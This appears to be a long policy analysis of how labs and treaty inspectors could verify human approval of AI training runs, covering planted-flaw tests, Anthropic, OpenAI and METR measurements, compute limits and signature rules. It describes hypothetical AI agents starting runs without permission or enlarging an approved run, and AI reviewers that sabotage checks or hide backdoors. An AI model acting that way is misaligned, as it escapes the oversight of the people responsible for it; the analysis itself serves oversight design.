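### Planting flawed requests

A lab can also test approvers by sending them something they ought to refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors, which it calls canaries, in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing the agent notices. If the person misses them, the employer could offer a break, a different task or more training.

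Chan and colleagues propose that labs report a related measure, the percentage of staged sabotage attempts that their oversight catches. In a closed copy of the lab's working environment, an AI system would follow instructions to sabotage experiments, hide backdoors in code or manipulate test results. The proposal covers a lab's oversight systems in general, including automated monitors, so a lab could score 95% even if no person caught anything. To test human approvers, the lab would have to count only the attempts they caught themselves, in requests that the automated monitors had let through.

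For example, the director might receive a plan with a budget of 2 trillion tokens in the summary but 6 trillion in the attached settings. If she refuses or asks about the mismatch, she has caught the flaw. If she approves, a hidden block stops the launch and somebody tells her afterwards.

This comes close to testing whether the approver would stop a bad run, which is what the Beijing rule needs, but it doesn't quite test comprehension. She could spot that two numbers differ without understanding what either means for the model, or understand the run very well and miss the mismatch on a busy day.

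The score also depends on who writes the flaws. A lab that wants a good result can plant obvious ones, so the inspector should write or at least choose them. The lab should also mix in sound requests and count how many the director rejects, since a director who rejects everything would catch every flaw.

The small number of approvals is a bigger difficulty for training runs. If the director catches nine of ten planted flaws, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A hundred planted requests would narrow the range, but a director who decides on five large runs a month would then be reading mostly fake requests. Planting flaws works better for pull requests and agents' permission prompts, because people approve so many of them.

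People look harder when they know they are being tested, which spoils the measurement, though a director who expects an occasional fake request may also read the real ones more carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that the method is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results in performance reviews. Approvers would then have an incentive to learn to spot planted flaws, which may not resemble real ones.

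### Tracing defects back to the review

Chan and colleagues also propose working backwards from defects. The lab would randomly sample what its AI systems produced, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item, it would record what kind of human review the item received, how much AI helped with it, and any defects, including how serious they were and when somebody found them. If serious defects were as common after a long human review as after a ten-second approval, the long reviews would not be achieving much.

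Comparing the failure rates of closely and lightly reviewed changes can easily mislead, because a sensible lab reviews its riskiest changes most closely. Suppose people carefully review the 100 riskiest changes and approve 900 routine ones with little review. Later, 5 of the risky changes and 9 of the routine ones cause failures. The failure rates are 5% and 1%, so careful review looks harmful, even if 20 of the risky changes would have failed without it. A fairer comparison would take changes of similar risk and decide at random how closely people review each one.

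The lab should also count only defects that got past the review, or its most thorough reviewers will appear to have the most defective work. Chan and colleagues add that labs may use "review" to mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit, and that checks designed for human mistakes may miss mistakes made by AI. People may also disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. Bodkin and colleagues object that the results arrive late and include no threshold at which a lab should stop.

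Few labs will have enough large training runs for such statistics, but a single defect can still be informative. Suppose the flagship model was trained on the wrong data. The inspector can recover the plan as the director saw it and check whether it contained the error. If it did, she may have misunderstood the plan, or the error may look obvious only in hindsight. The inspector could give the same plan to several qualified people who don't know what went wrong. If most of them also miss the error, her approval is weak evidence that she didn't understand the plan.

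## What has been learned so far from records inside AI labs

No one has published an attempt to trace a training run at a leading lab back to the person who approved it. The closest work is from the second half of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published measurements from their own internal records, and an outside research group spent 11 weeks studying how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. All three studies examined the pace and automation of research, so any evidence they contain about approvals is incidental.

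### Who did the work at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic released figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Reuters reported that the company plans to publish such measures regularly.

For the first measure, Anthropic needed a list of the work its people and agents do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of which were the narrowest categories of task. Claude then investigated how the tasks were done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated them on Epoch AI's automation scale.

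By this method, the share of work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In August, Claude was at least collaborating (AL3 or higher) on more than 90% of the work.

An inspector could copy much of this method. One person reading 15,000 tasks at ten minutes each would need 2,500 hours, but an AI system can read them far faster. With so many tasks, chance probably has little effect on the result. The ratings are a bigger worry because Claude both investigated and graded Claude's work. An inspector would want people to regrade a random sample.

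The ratings show who did the work but not who authorised it. If Claude led a large-scale test of the new optimiser, the test would get an AL4 rating whether the research director had approved it or an agent had started it without asking anyone. The list also leaves out work nobody wrote down, so it could easily miss a decision executives made in a meeting.

Anthropic could use the same method to study approvals by instead asking who agreed to each task, when, and which record shows this. It would also have to check all of its largest runs, since a random sample could miss them.

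### Blocked actions and flagged transcripts

Anthropic's second measure comes closer to approval because one of its monitoring systems checks what an agent is about to do and can block or change the action. In August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions. According to IT之家, the system had blocked about one in 47,000 of them, which is more than 20,000 in a month.

Software made those refusals, and the actions it allowed did not have human approval either. A person would need almost 32 years to make a billion decisions at one second each. People can therefore approve only the few kinds of action that a lab selects for human review. The published figures don't include how often agents stopped for a person's decision or how often the person said no.

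The low block rate is also hard to interpret, for the same reason as a director's refusal rate. Agents may rarely attempt anything dangerous, or the monitor may miss most of the dangerous actions they attempt. A test with planted dangerous actions would help distinguish these explanations.

A second system reviews transcripts of what agents have already done. It flags around 100,000 a week for further examination, and a person sees the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. This is monitoring and can't authorise an action, because the agent has already finished.

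Sending the most worrying transcripts to human reviewers is a sensible way to catch serious incidents, but reviewers learn little from it about the other 99,950. If they also read 59 of those at random and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident that less than 5% of the rest were serious. That could still mean about 5,000 serious cases a week, so they would need a much larger sample to rule out a few hundred.

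### Launches and decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared eleven days before Anthropic's figures. OpenAI had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI now says it has reached that goal. It also says that people remain in charge of what to research and which findings to follow up, and that they "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

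That last statement is about approval, and an inspector would want to test it. OpenAI's figures are mostly about the amount of work. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that by mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

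OpenAI also sorted the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents into Epoch AI's categories and measured each category by how much text the agents produced. Only a small part of that text came from tasks such as deciding what to do, or whether to continue or stop. 龙 concludes that people still make most of these choices.

The conclusion may be right, but the amount of text is weak evidence for it. An agent might produce hundreds of thousands of tokens when rewriting a training library but needs only one word to authorise a training run. Even if agents made every launch decision at OpenAI, those decisions could be a tiny share of what they wrote.

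The figure for launching, monitoring and debugging runs deserves more attention from an inspector. Between January and August, agents' output on this work grew by 133,100 tokens a day per researcher. Only research and infrastructure code (198,200) and technical help and review (158,800) grew more. Agents are evidently much more active at the stage where a training run begins, though the figure combines starting a run with monitoring and fixing it.

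OpenAI has also tracked experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and the figure reached a new high in August 2026. The company therefore has some way to count experiments, but to measure approvals it would also need to record who or what launched each large experiment and which person approved it beforehand.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the work of a small team from METR, a research organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of AI models. From August to October, the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased Anthropic models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR calls the access unprecedented and says it also received forecasts for a future model, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI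 in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A summary by Globaia adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included.

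METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. So people at Anthropic were still closely involved in that work. This makes it more plausible that they also decided on the largest runs, but it isn't evidence that they approved any particular run before it started. METR lists measurements, analyses, forecasts and interviews among its material, but doesn't mention tickets, code reviews or launch permissions, which a team studying how fast a lab is moving has little reason to request.

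The access affected what METR could conclude. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration. He thinks the data on Anthropic's internal models rules out a single jump with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, which someone could still argue for from the public models alone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, then compared the assessment with Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company seemed to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This is a rare case of an outsider using evidence from inside a lab to judge whether one of the lab's own rules applies.

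Readers can check only part of that evidence. Under the terms of the exercise, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

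A finding about approvals would reveal much less. An inspector could report that a lab started 400 large runs, that people approved 310 of them, and that one unapproved run began on 14 March, without mentioning an optimiser or a dataset. The files used to reach that finding would be as sensitive as anything METR saw. Redacting the report would keep their contents from the public, but not from the inspector, who may work for a rival government.

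Earlier reviews by METR began with documents that Anthropic had written. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied redacted and unredacted drafts along with other materials. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report's claims about the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR was particularly critical of a survey of how staff used the company's models, citing its sample size, the detail and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen, through other work with the company.

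The same weaknesses would affect a lab's claim that "our researchers confirm that a person approves every large run". If the lab backed the claim with a survey and a summary of internal records, an outsider could not find a run that both omitted.

### How much access an inspector would need

The proposal for whole-lab inspection rests on the claim that looking for prohibited training runs may be "largely trivial" with inspectors on site. AI Frontiers supports this claim by saying that most labs keep logs of experiments and jobs, and also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data and help with automation. Inspectors could have AI systems search these records for possible violations. They would also question employees and examine the hardware, so the proposal does not depend on records alone.

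Screen recordings would be especially useful for finding approvals given without real review. A file log can show that the research director's account opened the flagship plan at 16:26, but a recording might show her scrolling through it and stopping to check the token budget, or it might show an agent operating her browser. How much the recordings would help depends on whether the lab also records its senior staff and how long it keeps the footage.

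The obvious objection to letting a rival's inspectors see so much is that they could learn trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that inspection would change little because the secrets leak anyway: researchers change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company Slack, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks.

Anthropic's redactions suggest that at least one lab believes its competitors couldn't easily get the information it withheld. A company may overvalue its secrets, though, and what labs consider too sensitive to share can change. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the company's pretraining loss curve, a record of how well successive models predicted text after the first stage of training. Labs rarely release such data, but Kaplan did so because his counterpart at OpenAI had published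 a similar curve a month earlier. Governments might get more access by asking competing labs for the same records at the same time.

Scher is less confident. He informally weighs the costs and benefits of twelve mechanisms for labs that have declared themselves and ranks them by priority. AI-assisted code review is first, full-time auditors second, monitoring software on employees' devices third, and record-keeping with disclosure on request tenth. One reason to prefer auditors is that they can observe daily operations, whereas an inspector who requests records has to know what to ask for. A request for "all tickets concerning large runs" would not reveal a run that an agent launched without a ticket.

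Scher also points out that if AI does the reading, someone has to make sure that the right review takes place every time, and that the AI reviewer is competent, hard to manipulate and not trying to sabotage the check. AI Frontiers would allow inspectors to use the company's own agents for the search. Those agents seem a poor choice for investigating whether a lab's agents started runs without permission, and an outside model would be safer.

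Both sides want people inside the lab, so they disagree less about the method than about how well it would work. The Anthropic exercise with 15,000 tasks supports AI Frontiers, because it showed that a lab can gather work records from several systems and have AI sort them. METR's exercise was less encouraging, even though Anthropic cooperated. After 11 weeks, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain about it.

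METR's question was harder, though, because estimating how much AI has sped up research requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. Whether somebody approved a particular run before it started is a question about one event, and a good ticket and job log can nearly settle it. Checking approvals should therefore be easier if the lab has kept the records, but "largely trivial" still seems too optimistic for judging whether those approvals were real.

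METR's two 2026 reports give some support to Scher's ranking. A document written by the lab did not persuade METR in May, but access to data and staff led it to a definite, though rough, estimate in November. The reports asked different questions about different periods, so they are not a controlled comparison.

| Arrangement | Who decides what outsiders see | Status | Use for tracing approvals |
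|---|---|---|---|
| The lab publishes its own figures | The lab | Anthropic and OpenAI have done this | Could give an approved share, but nobody outside could check it |
| Outsiders review the lab's written case | Mostly the lab | METR has done this at Anthropic | Could expose a weak argument, but probably not a missing run |
| Outsiders get internal data for some weeks | The lab, on agreed terms | METR has done this at Anthropic | Could trace a sample of runs if the lab supplied the job log |
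| Evaluators work inside the lab | The lab, which promises access like that of its own risk teams | Anthropic has announced it | Could note large runs as they begin |
| Inspectors request records | The inspector, who has to know what exists | A proposal | Could trace known runs |
| Inspectors read all systems and question staff | The inspector | A proposal | Could search for runs without approvals and question the approvers |

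### Volunteers and labs with something to hide

Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators is the strongest of these arrangements that a lab has offered. Anthropic would give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what its risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. The announcement does not list human approvals among the measures, but an evaluator with that much access could probably trace them while the people involved still remembered what they had approved.

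The company would still choose whom to invite and, unless a law or contract prevented it, could stop inviting them. A lab that volunteers is likely to have better records than one that refuses, so a high approved share at Anthropic would be weak evidence about its competitors. There is some support for going further. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, and according to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. Endorsing the development of such tools is a much smaller commitment than giving a Chinese inspector access to the job log.

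Scher distinguishes known labs that generally obey the law from secret state projects that may be very good at security. Most of what Anthropic and METR have learned applies only to the first kind. A cooperative lab that withholds a file is probably doing so because the file contains something valuable, but a lab that has broken an agreement may give the same reason, and the inspector can't tell from the refusal whether it is true.

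A lab may be able to hide a forbidden run without refusing inspectors access. It could give them its full ticket system but approve the run in a conversation that is never recorded there. It could start the run on rented chips, so that the complete log of its own cluster wouldn't show it. It could also suggest which employees to interview. Fifteen helpful people were enough to inform METR about the pace of research, but 15 chosen by a dishonest lab might never have heard of the run.

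Treaties can take some of these choices away from the host. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff at a facility and lets member states demand short-notice challenge inspections that the inspected state cannot refuse. No state has ever demanded one, so their effect on an unwilling host is unknown. Scher also suggests rewarding whistleblowers, modelled on an American programme for financial offences. That programme pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Starting a large training run usually takes more than one person, and any of them could report that nobody approved it.

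Redaction would also need different rules under an agreement. METR could publish a conclusion while Anthropic withheld much of the supporting material, because no penalty depended on the result. Under an agreement, the inspector should class a run as undetermined if the lab refuses to show its approval, and should report how many runs are undetermined because of missing files and how many because of refusals. If most of the refusals concerned the lab's largest runs, the other governments would have good reason to demand a closer look.

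## Whether an agreement should depend on human approvals

The case for requiring human approvals assumes that some decisions are too consequential for an AI system to make alone, that a required approval gives a responsible person the chance to stop a bad decision, and that inspectors can check that the approval happened. There are serious objections to all three assumptions, and negotiators have other rules to choose from.

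### The three premises

An AI reviewer may judge a training run better than a person would. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people missed about 86% and the automated classifier missed about 11%. If their mistakes were independent, requiring approval from both would reduce the misses from 11% to about 9.5% (0.86 × 0.11), a small gain for the delay that adding a person causes.

But that calculation assumes that the AI reviewer works as intended. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, considers the risk that AI systems become able to sabotage research and align the next model to their own aims instead of people's. A reviewer built on such a model might pass every harmful plan. The person would then be the only check left, and catching 14% of harmful plans is better than catching none. So the first premise can hold even if people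 are worse judges than AI, as long as they make mistakes for different reasons. It is most convincing for successor runs, where an AI system helps to decide what will replace it, and hardly applies to a routine software fix.

The second premise is more awkward to defend because the research director works for the lab. If the chief executive wants the flagship run and a competitor is two months ahead, the director will probably approve it. Requiring her approval limits what agents can do on their own but does little to restrain the lab. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives the decision on mid-sized runs to outside inspectors, who don't have this conflict of interest.

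The Beijing rule mainly addresses a different danger, AI systems improving themselves without anyone deciding that they should. An insider's approval does help with that. It also means that at least one person knew about each large run beforehand, and an inspector can question that person. Scher argues that once researchers are required to register their plans in advance, an unregistered project is hard to explain as an accident. The same would be true of a large run without an approval.

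Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. Feeling accountable helps only if the approver has time to check.

As for the third premise, inspectors can most easily check the parts of an approval that matter least, such as its time and the version it covered. A lab could produce perfect signatures without exercising any control. Looking for signs of empty approval and questioning the approvers would make this harder but not impossible. Inspectors can do better at finding runs that nobody approved, which is a good reason to keep the requirement but not to make the whole agreement depend on it.

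### Limits on compute and on new models

An agreement could instead limit something that inspectors can count. The AI Futures Project wrote its proposals for American regulation but thinks broadly similar ones would suit an international agreement. One proposal would require leading companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive internal access would check this division without needing to find out what a director was thinking.

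Safety research is hard to distinguish from research that makes models more capable, so the proposal relies on publication. A company would publish the results of everything it ran on the safety share, and the code too, apart from approved exceptions. If it used that share to improve its own models, it would pay for all the work while its competitors got the benefits. However, researchers might keep their most advanced code out of these experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked.

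Compute limits still depend on complete records. The lab with the hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s couldn't account for about 5% of its chip-hours, which could have been used to run a hidden second research programme as large as the permitted one.

A percentage limit also allows a large lab to do a lot. If that lab put its permitted 5% for one quarter into a single run, the run would be about twice the size of DeepSeek-R1's. The rule would slow the lab down, but the lab could still train a successor. Somebody would have to decide whether it should.

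Auditors also can't avoid questions of purpose. A company could sell computing time to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data. On paper, that would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and auditors would have to check that too.

Its own main objection is that a fixed percentage provides most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable. The pace of progress is also only a rough proxy for risk. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher making a similar complaint about red lines in general: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it.

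Another proposal would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If the flagship model finished in December, the lab could not run its research agents on it until September, whatever approvals the director had signed. The AI Futures Project expects this rule to slow progress more at high levels of capability than at low ones, the reverse of the compute rule. The public would also probably get each model before the lab used it for research, which would give society more time to respond.

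Inspectors could take the finishing date from the job log, but they would still have to judge which uses count as AI research and whether to allow exceptions for testing, safety work and monitoring. The rule would also need to specify whether the nine months start again when a lab trains an old model a little further.

Unlike approvals, both limits apply even when everyone at the lab wants to go ahead. But they leave gaps, since an edit to an agent's permissions uses almost no compute and neither limit requires a person to decide on it.

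### Leaving people to handle the exceptions

A lab could also keep people involved but ask for their approval less often. Bodkin and colleagues describe "Steps of AI Adoption", which Boris Cherny published in July 2026. At the third step, where Cherny places Anthropic, the safeguards are automated reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, and people step in only for exceptions.

A director who receives three flagged plans a week can read them properly, which she can't do with 60 requests in an afternoon. But software decides what counts as an exception. If the AI reviewer treats a successor run as routine, no person hears about it beforehand, and an inspector has no human decision to examine.

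Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to software development with AI agents, describes a compromise. Automated reviewers check every change, and people also review regulated and critical code. Managers write down in advance which actions need a person's approval. For example, agents can release software freely in a test environment, but a named release manager must authorise any release to customers. The agent that wrote the code cannot approve it, and the company can enforce this rule through central settings that individual engineers can't switch off.

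An AI lab could use the same arrangement for successor runs, internal deployment and changes to agents' permissions. Under an agreement, the governments would write the list, and software would not decide whether a listed action needed a person's approval. The lab could then manage everything else by exception.

### Intercom's revert rates

Intercom has published what looks like strong evidence for automated review. Engineers later undid 5.39% of the changes that people wrote for its backend (the software on its servers) and 0.53% of those that AI wrote. For the frontend (the part users see), the rates were 2.00% and 0.22%.

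These figures compare code by who wrote it, not who approved it. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, but AI approves only about 19% without a human reviewer. Even if all of that 19% came from agents, people would have approved at least 74 of every 93 agent-driven changes, or about 80%. If the figures cover similar periods, people approved most of the AI-written code with the low revert rate. Intercom nonetheless presents the low rate as a success for its automated pipeline.

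The AI may also have worked on easier changes. Suppose that engineers revert 0.2% of easy changes and 8% of hard ones, whoever wrote them. If 96% of the AI's changes are easy, its revert rate is 0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 8%, or about 0.5%. If 35% of the human changes are easy, the human revert rate is about 5.3%. A difference in difficulty could therefore produce the whole tenfold gap even if people and AI wrote equally good code.

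Intercom doesn't report how difficult the changes were, but those written by people and those written by agents may differ. When agents write nearly all the changes, the few that people still write are probably unusual. Intercom's AI reviewer also refuses large changes, so its approvals are selective too. Rewind lets AI be the sole reviewer for a limited set of low-risk changes.

Intercom tested AI approval directly in a pilot with just over 100 pull requests, and engineers reverted none of them. That result is consistent with a true revert rate of up to about 3%, so the pilot was too small to show that AI approval was better than human approval. More favourable evidence is that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled, and that people had reviewed and approved all the product changes that caused earlier outages. A fairer test would randomly assign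 changes of similar size and risk to AI or human approval.

Even a good result would be weak evidence about training runs. Intercom's code reaches customers 12 minutes after merging on average, and an engineer can quickly undo a faulty change. A lab may not discover a bad decision about the flagship run until weeks later, after it has used the compute, or may never discover it. A revert rate also counts only the faults that somebody noticed.

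Automated review seems reasonable for routine code, but the evidence for letting it authorise a successor run is weak. An agreement should rely mainly on compute limits and delays, and require human approval for a short list of decisions that those limits still allow. Keeping the list short makes it practical for each approval to be demanding.

### Making those approvals checkable

A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule would settle what "approved" on a ticket means and tie the approval to one version. *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, requires a signed electronic record to include the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship (section 11.50). The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another record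 by ordinary means (section 11.70).

In the hypothetical case where an agent tripled the length of a run after the director approved it, such a signature would have covered only the approved 2-trillion-token plan. If the cluster had also rejected plans without a matching signature, the longer run could not have started.

An approval requirement is weak if someone can meet it just by filling in a box. Anthropic's playbook includes a sample script that blocks a release to customers if the approval field is empty, so any text in the field would satisfy it. The script is only an illustration, but a busy lab could easily copy it. Signing software can also present the meaning of a signature as a menu with "approval" already selected. Even Part 11 makes repeated signing easier. Someone who signs with a username and password needs both for the first signature in a session, but only one of them for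 each later signature. For successor runs, an agreement should require the full signing procedure every time.

Requiring approval from a named person with power to refuse prevents an AI reviewer from giving the approval, and prevents software from asking one colleague after another until somebody agrees. Part 11 requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual, whose identity the organisation has verified. But a lab could satisfy that rule by appointing a junior employee who signs whatever arrives. The agreement could make a refusal final unless a more senior person overruled it in writing, under their own name and with reasons, so that an inspector could see who had the real power.

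A limit on approvals per person deals with fatigue. If nobody could approve more than five consequential actions a day, the director's 60 requests would need 12 approvers or 12 days. The lab might combine 40 runs into one request, so the limit should count runs, not requests. The lab might also appoint a dozen approvers who know nothing about the work. Managers can also undermine the limit by rewarding speed. The playbook suggests measuring how long work waits at each approval point, which is useful for finding delays but risky as a way to judge approvers.

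If a lab keeps only approved requests, an inspector can't tell whether the approver ever refused one, or whether a team resubmitted a refused run under another name. The lab should keep every request, including those the team withdrew or rewrote, and link each new version to the old one. This record loses its value if teams discuss requests with the approver beforehand and submit only those they know will pass. Requiring a minimum number of refusals wouldn't help, because teams would submit hopeless proposals to meet it.

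A standing approval can outlast both the person who gave it and the circumstances in which it made sense. For example, permission for agents to start small runs might have been sensible for last year's model but not for its successor. A standing approval could lapse after 90 days, when the approver leaves, or when a new model takes over the agents, whichever comes first. Over time, approvers would probably come to renew everything with one click when a calendar reminder appears. To make this less likely, they should have to state how many runs have used a permission and how large the biggest was before renewing it.

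A second approver may catch an error that the first missed, or resist pressure that the first gave in to. If each approver independently missed 30% of bad plans, together they would miss 9%, but if the second always followed the first, they would still miss 30%. To keep their decisions independent, neither should see the other's answer before giving their own. They could also answer different questions. The research director might decide whether the run is worth doing as planned, and the head of safety whether the lab is ready to control the resulting model.

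Meeting these requirements would take a lab several hours for each successor run, which is little compared with weeks of computing. Applying them to every experiment would be unworkable, and people would soon fill in the forms without thinking.

### Personal liability

An agreement could also make people personally answerable for what they sign. Scher points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that requires chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' financial reports each quarter. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years.

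Both offences depend on what the officer knew. A similar penalty for approvals might encourage a director not to read plans carefully, since she can't knowingly misstate what she hasn't read. The signed statement should therefore include a claim about her own conduct, for example that she read the plan and asked about anything she didn't understand. If she hadn't read the plan, she would know that this claim was false.

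The periodic staff statements that Scher proposes, with at least five signatories, could also cover approvals. The signatories would state that the list of large runs is complete and that a person approved each run beforehand. Each should certify only what they can see, so that five people don't just repeat what one manager told them. The head of infrastructure could certify the job log, and someone in finance could certify payments to cloud providers. A lab that wanted to hide a run would then need several people to lie, and any of them might report it instead.

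Scher calls these statements inexpensive but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. A secret state project could choose loyal signatories or order people to sign. Criminal penalties would not help much, because the government that wanted the false statements would also be responsible for prosecuting them.

Liability can also fall on people who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system at the expense of the person nearest to it.

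One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Early news coverage blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that others had designed the control room and that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

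A research director could end up in the same position. If agents planned the flagship run, reviewed it and wrote a summary that left out the token budget, her signature would still be the easiest thing for the lab to point to afterwards. Better approval records would make the evidence against her clearer, but they might not show the decisions that left her with 60 requests and a poor summary.

An agreement can reduce this danger by punishing false statements rather than bad outcomes. It should penalize a director who certifies that she read a plan she never opened, but not one who read the plan, asked sensible questions and turned out to be wrong. Executives decide how many requests she gets, what information comes with them and whether her refusals stand, so they should have to certify those arrangements themselves and face the same penalties for lying.
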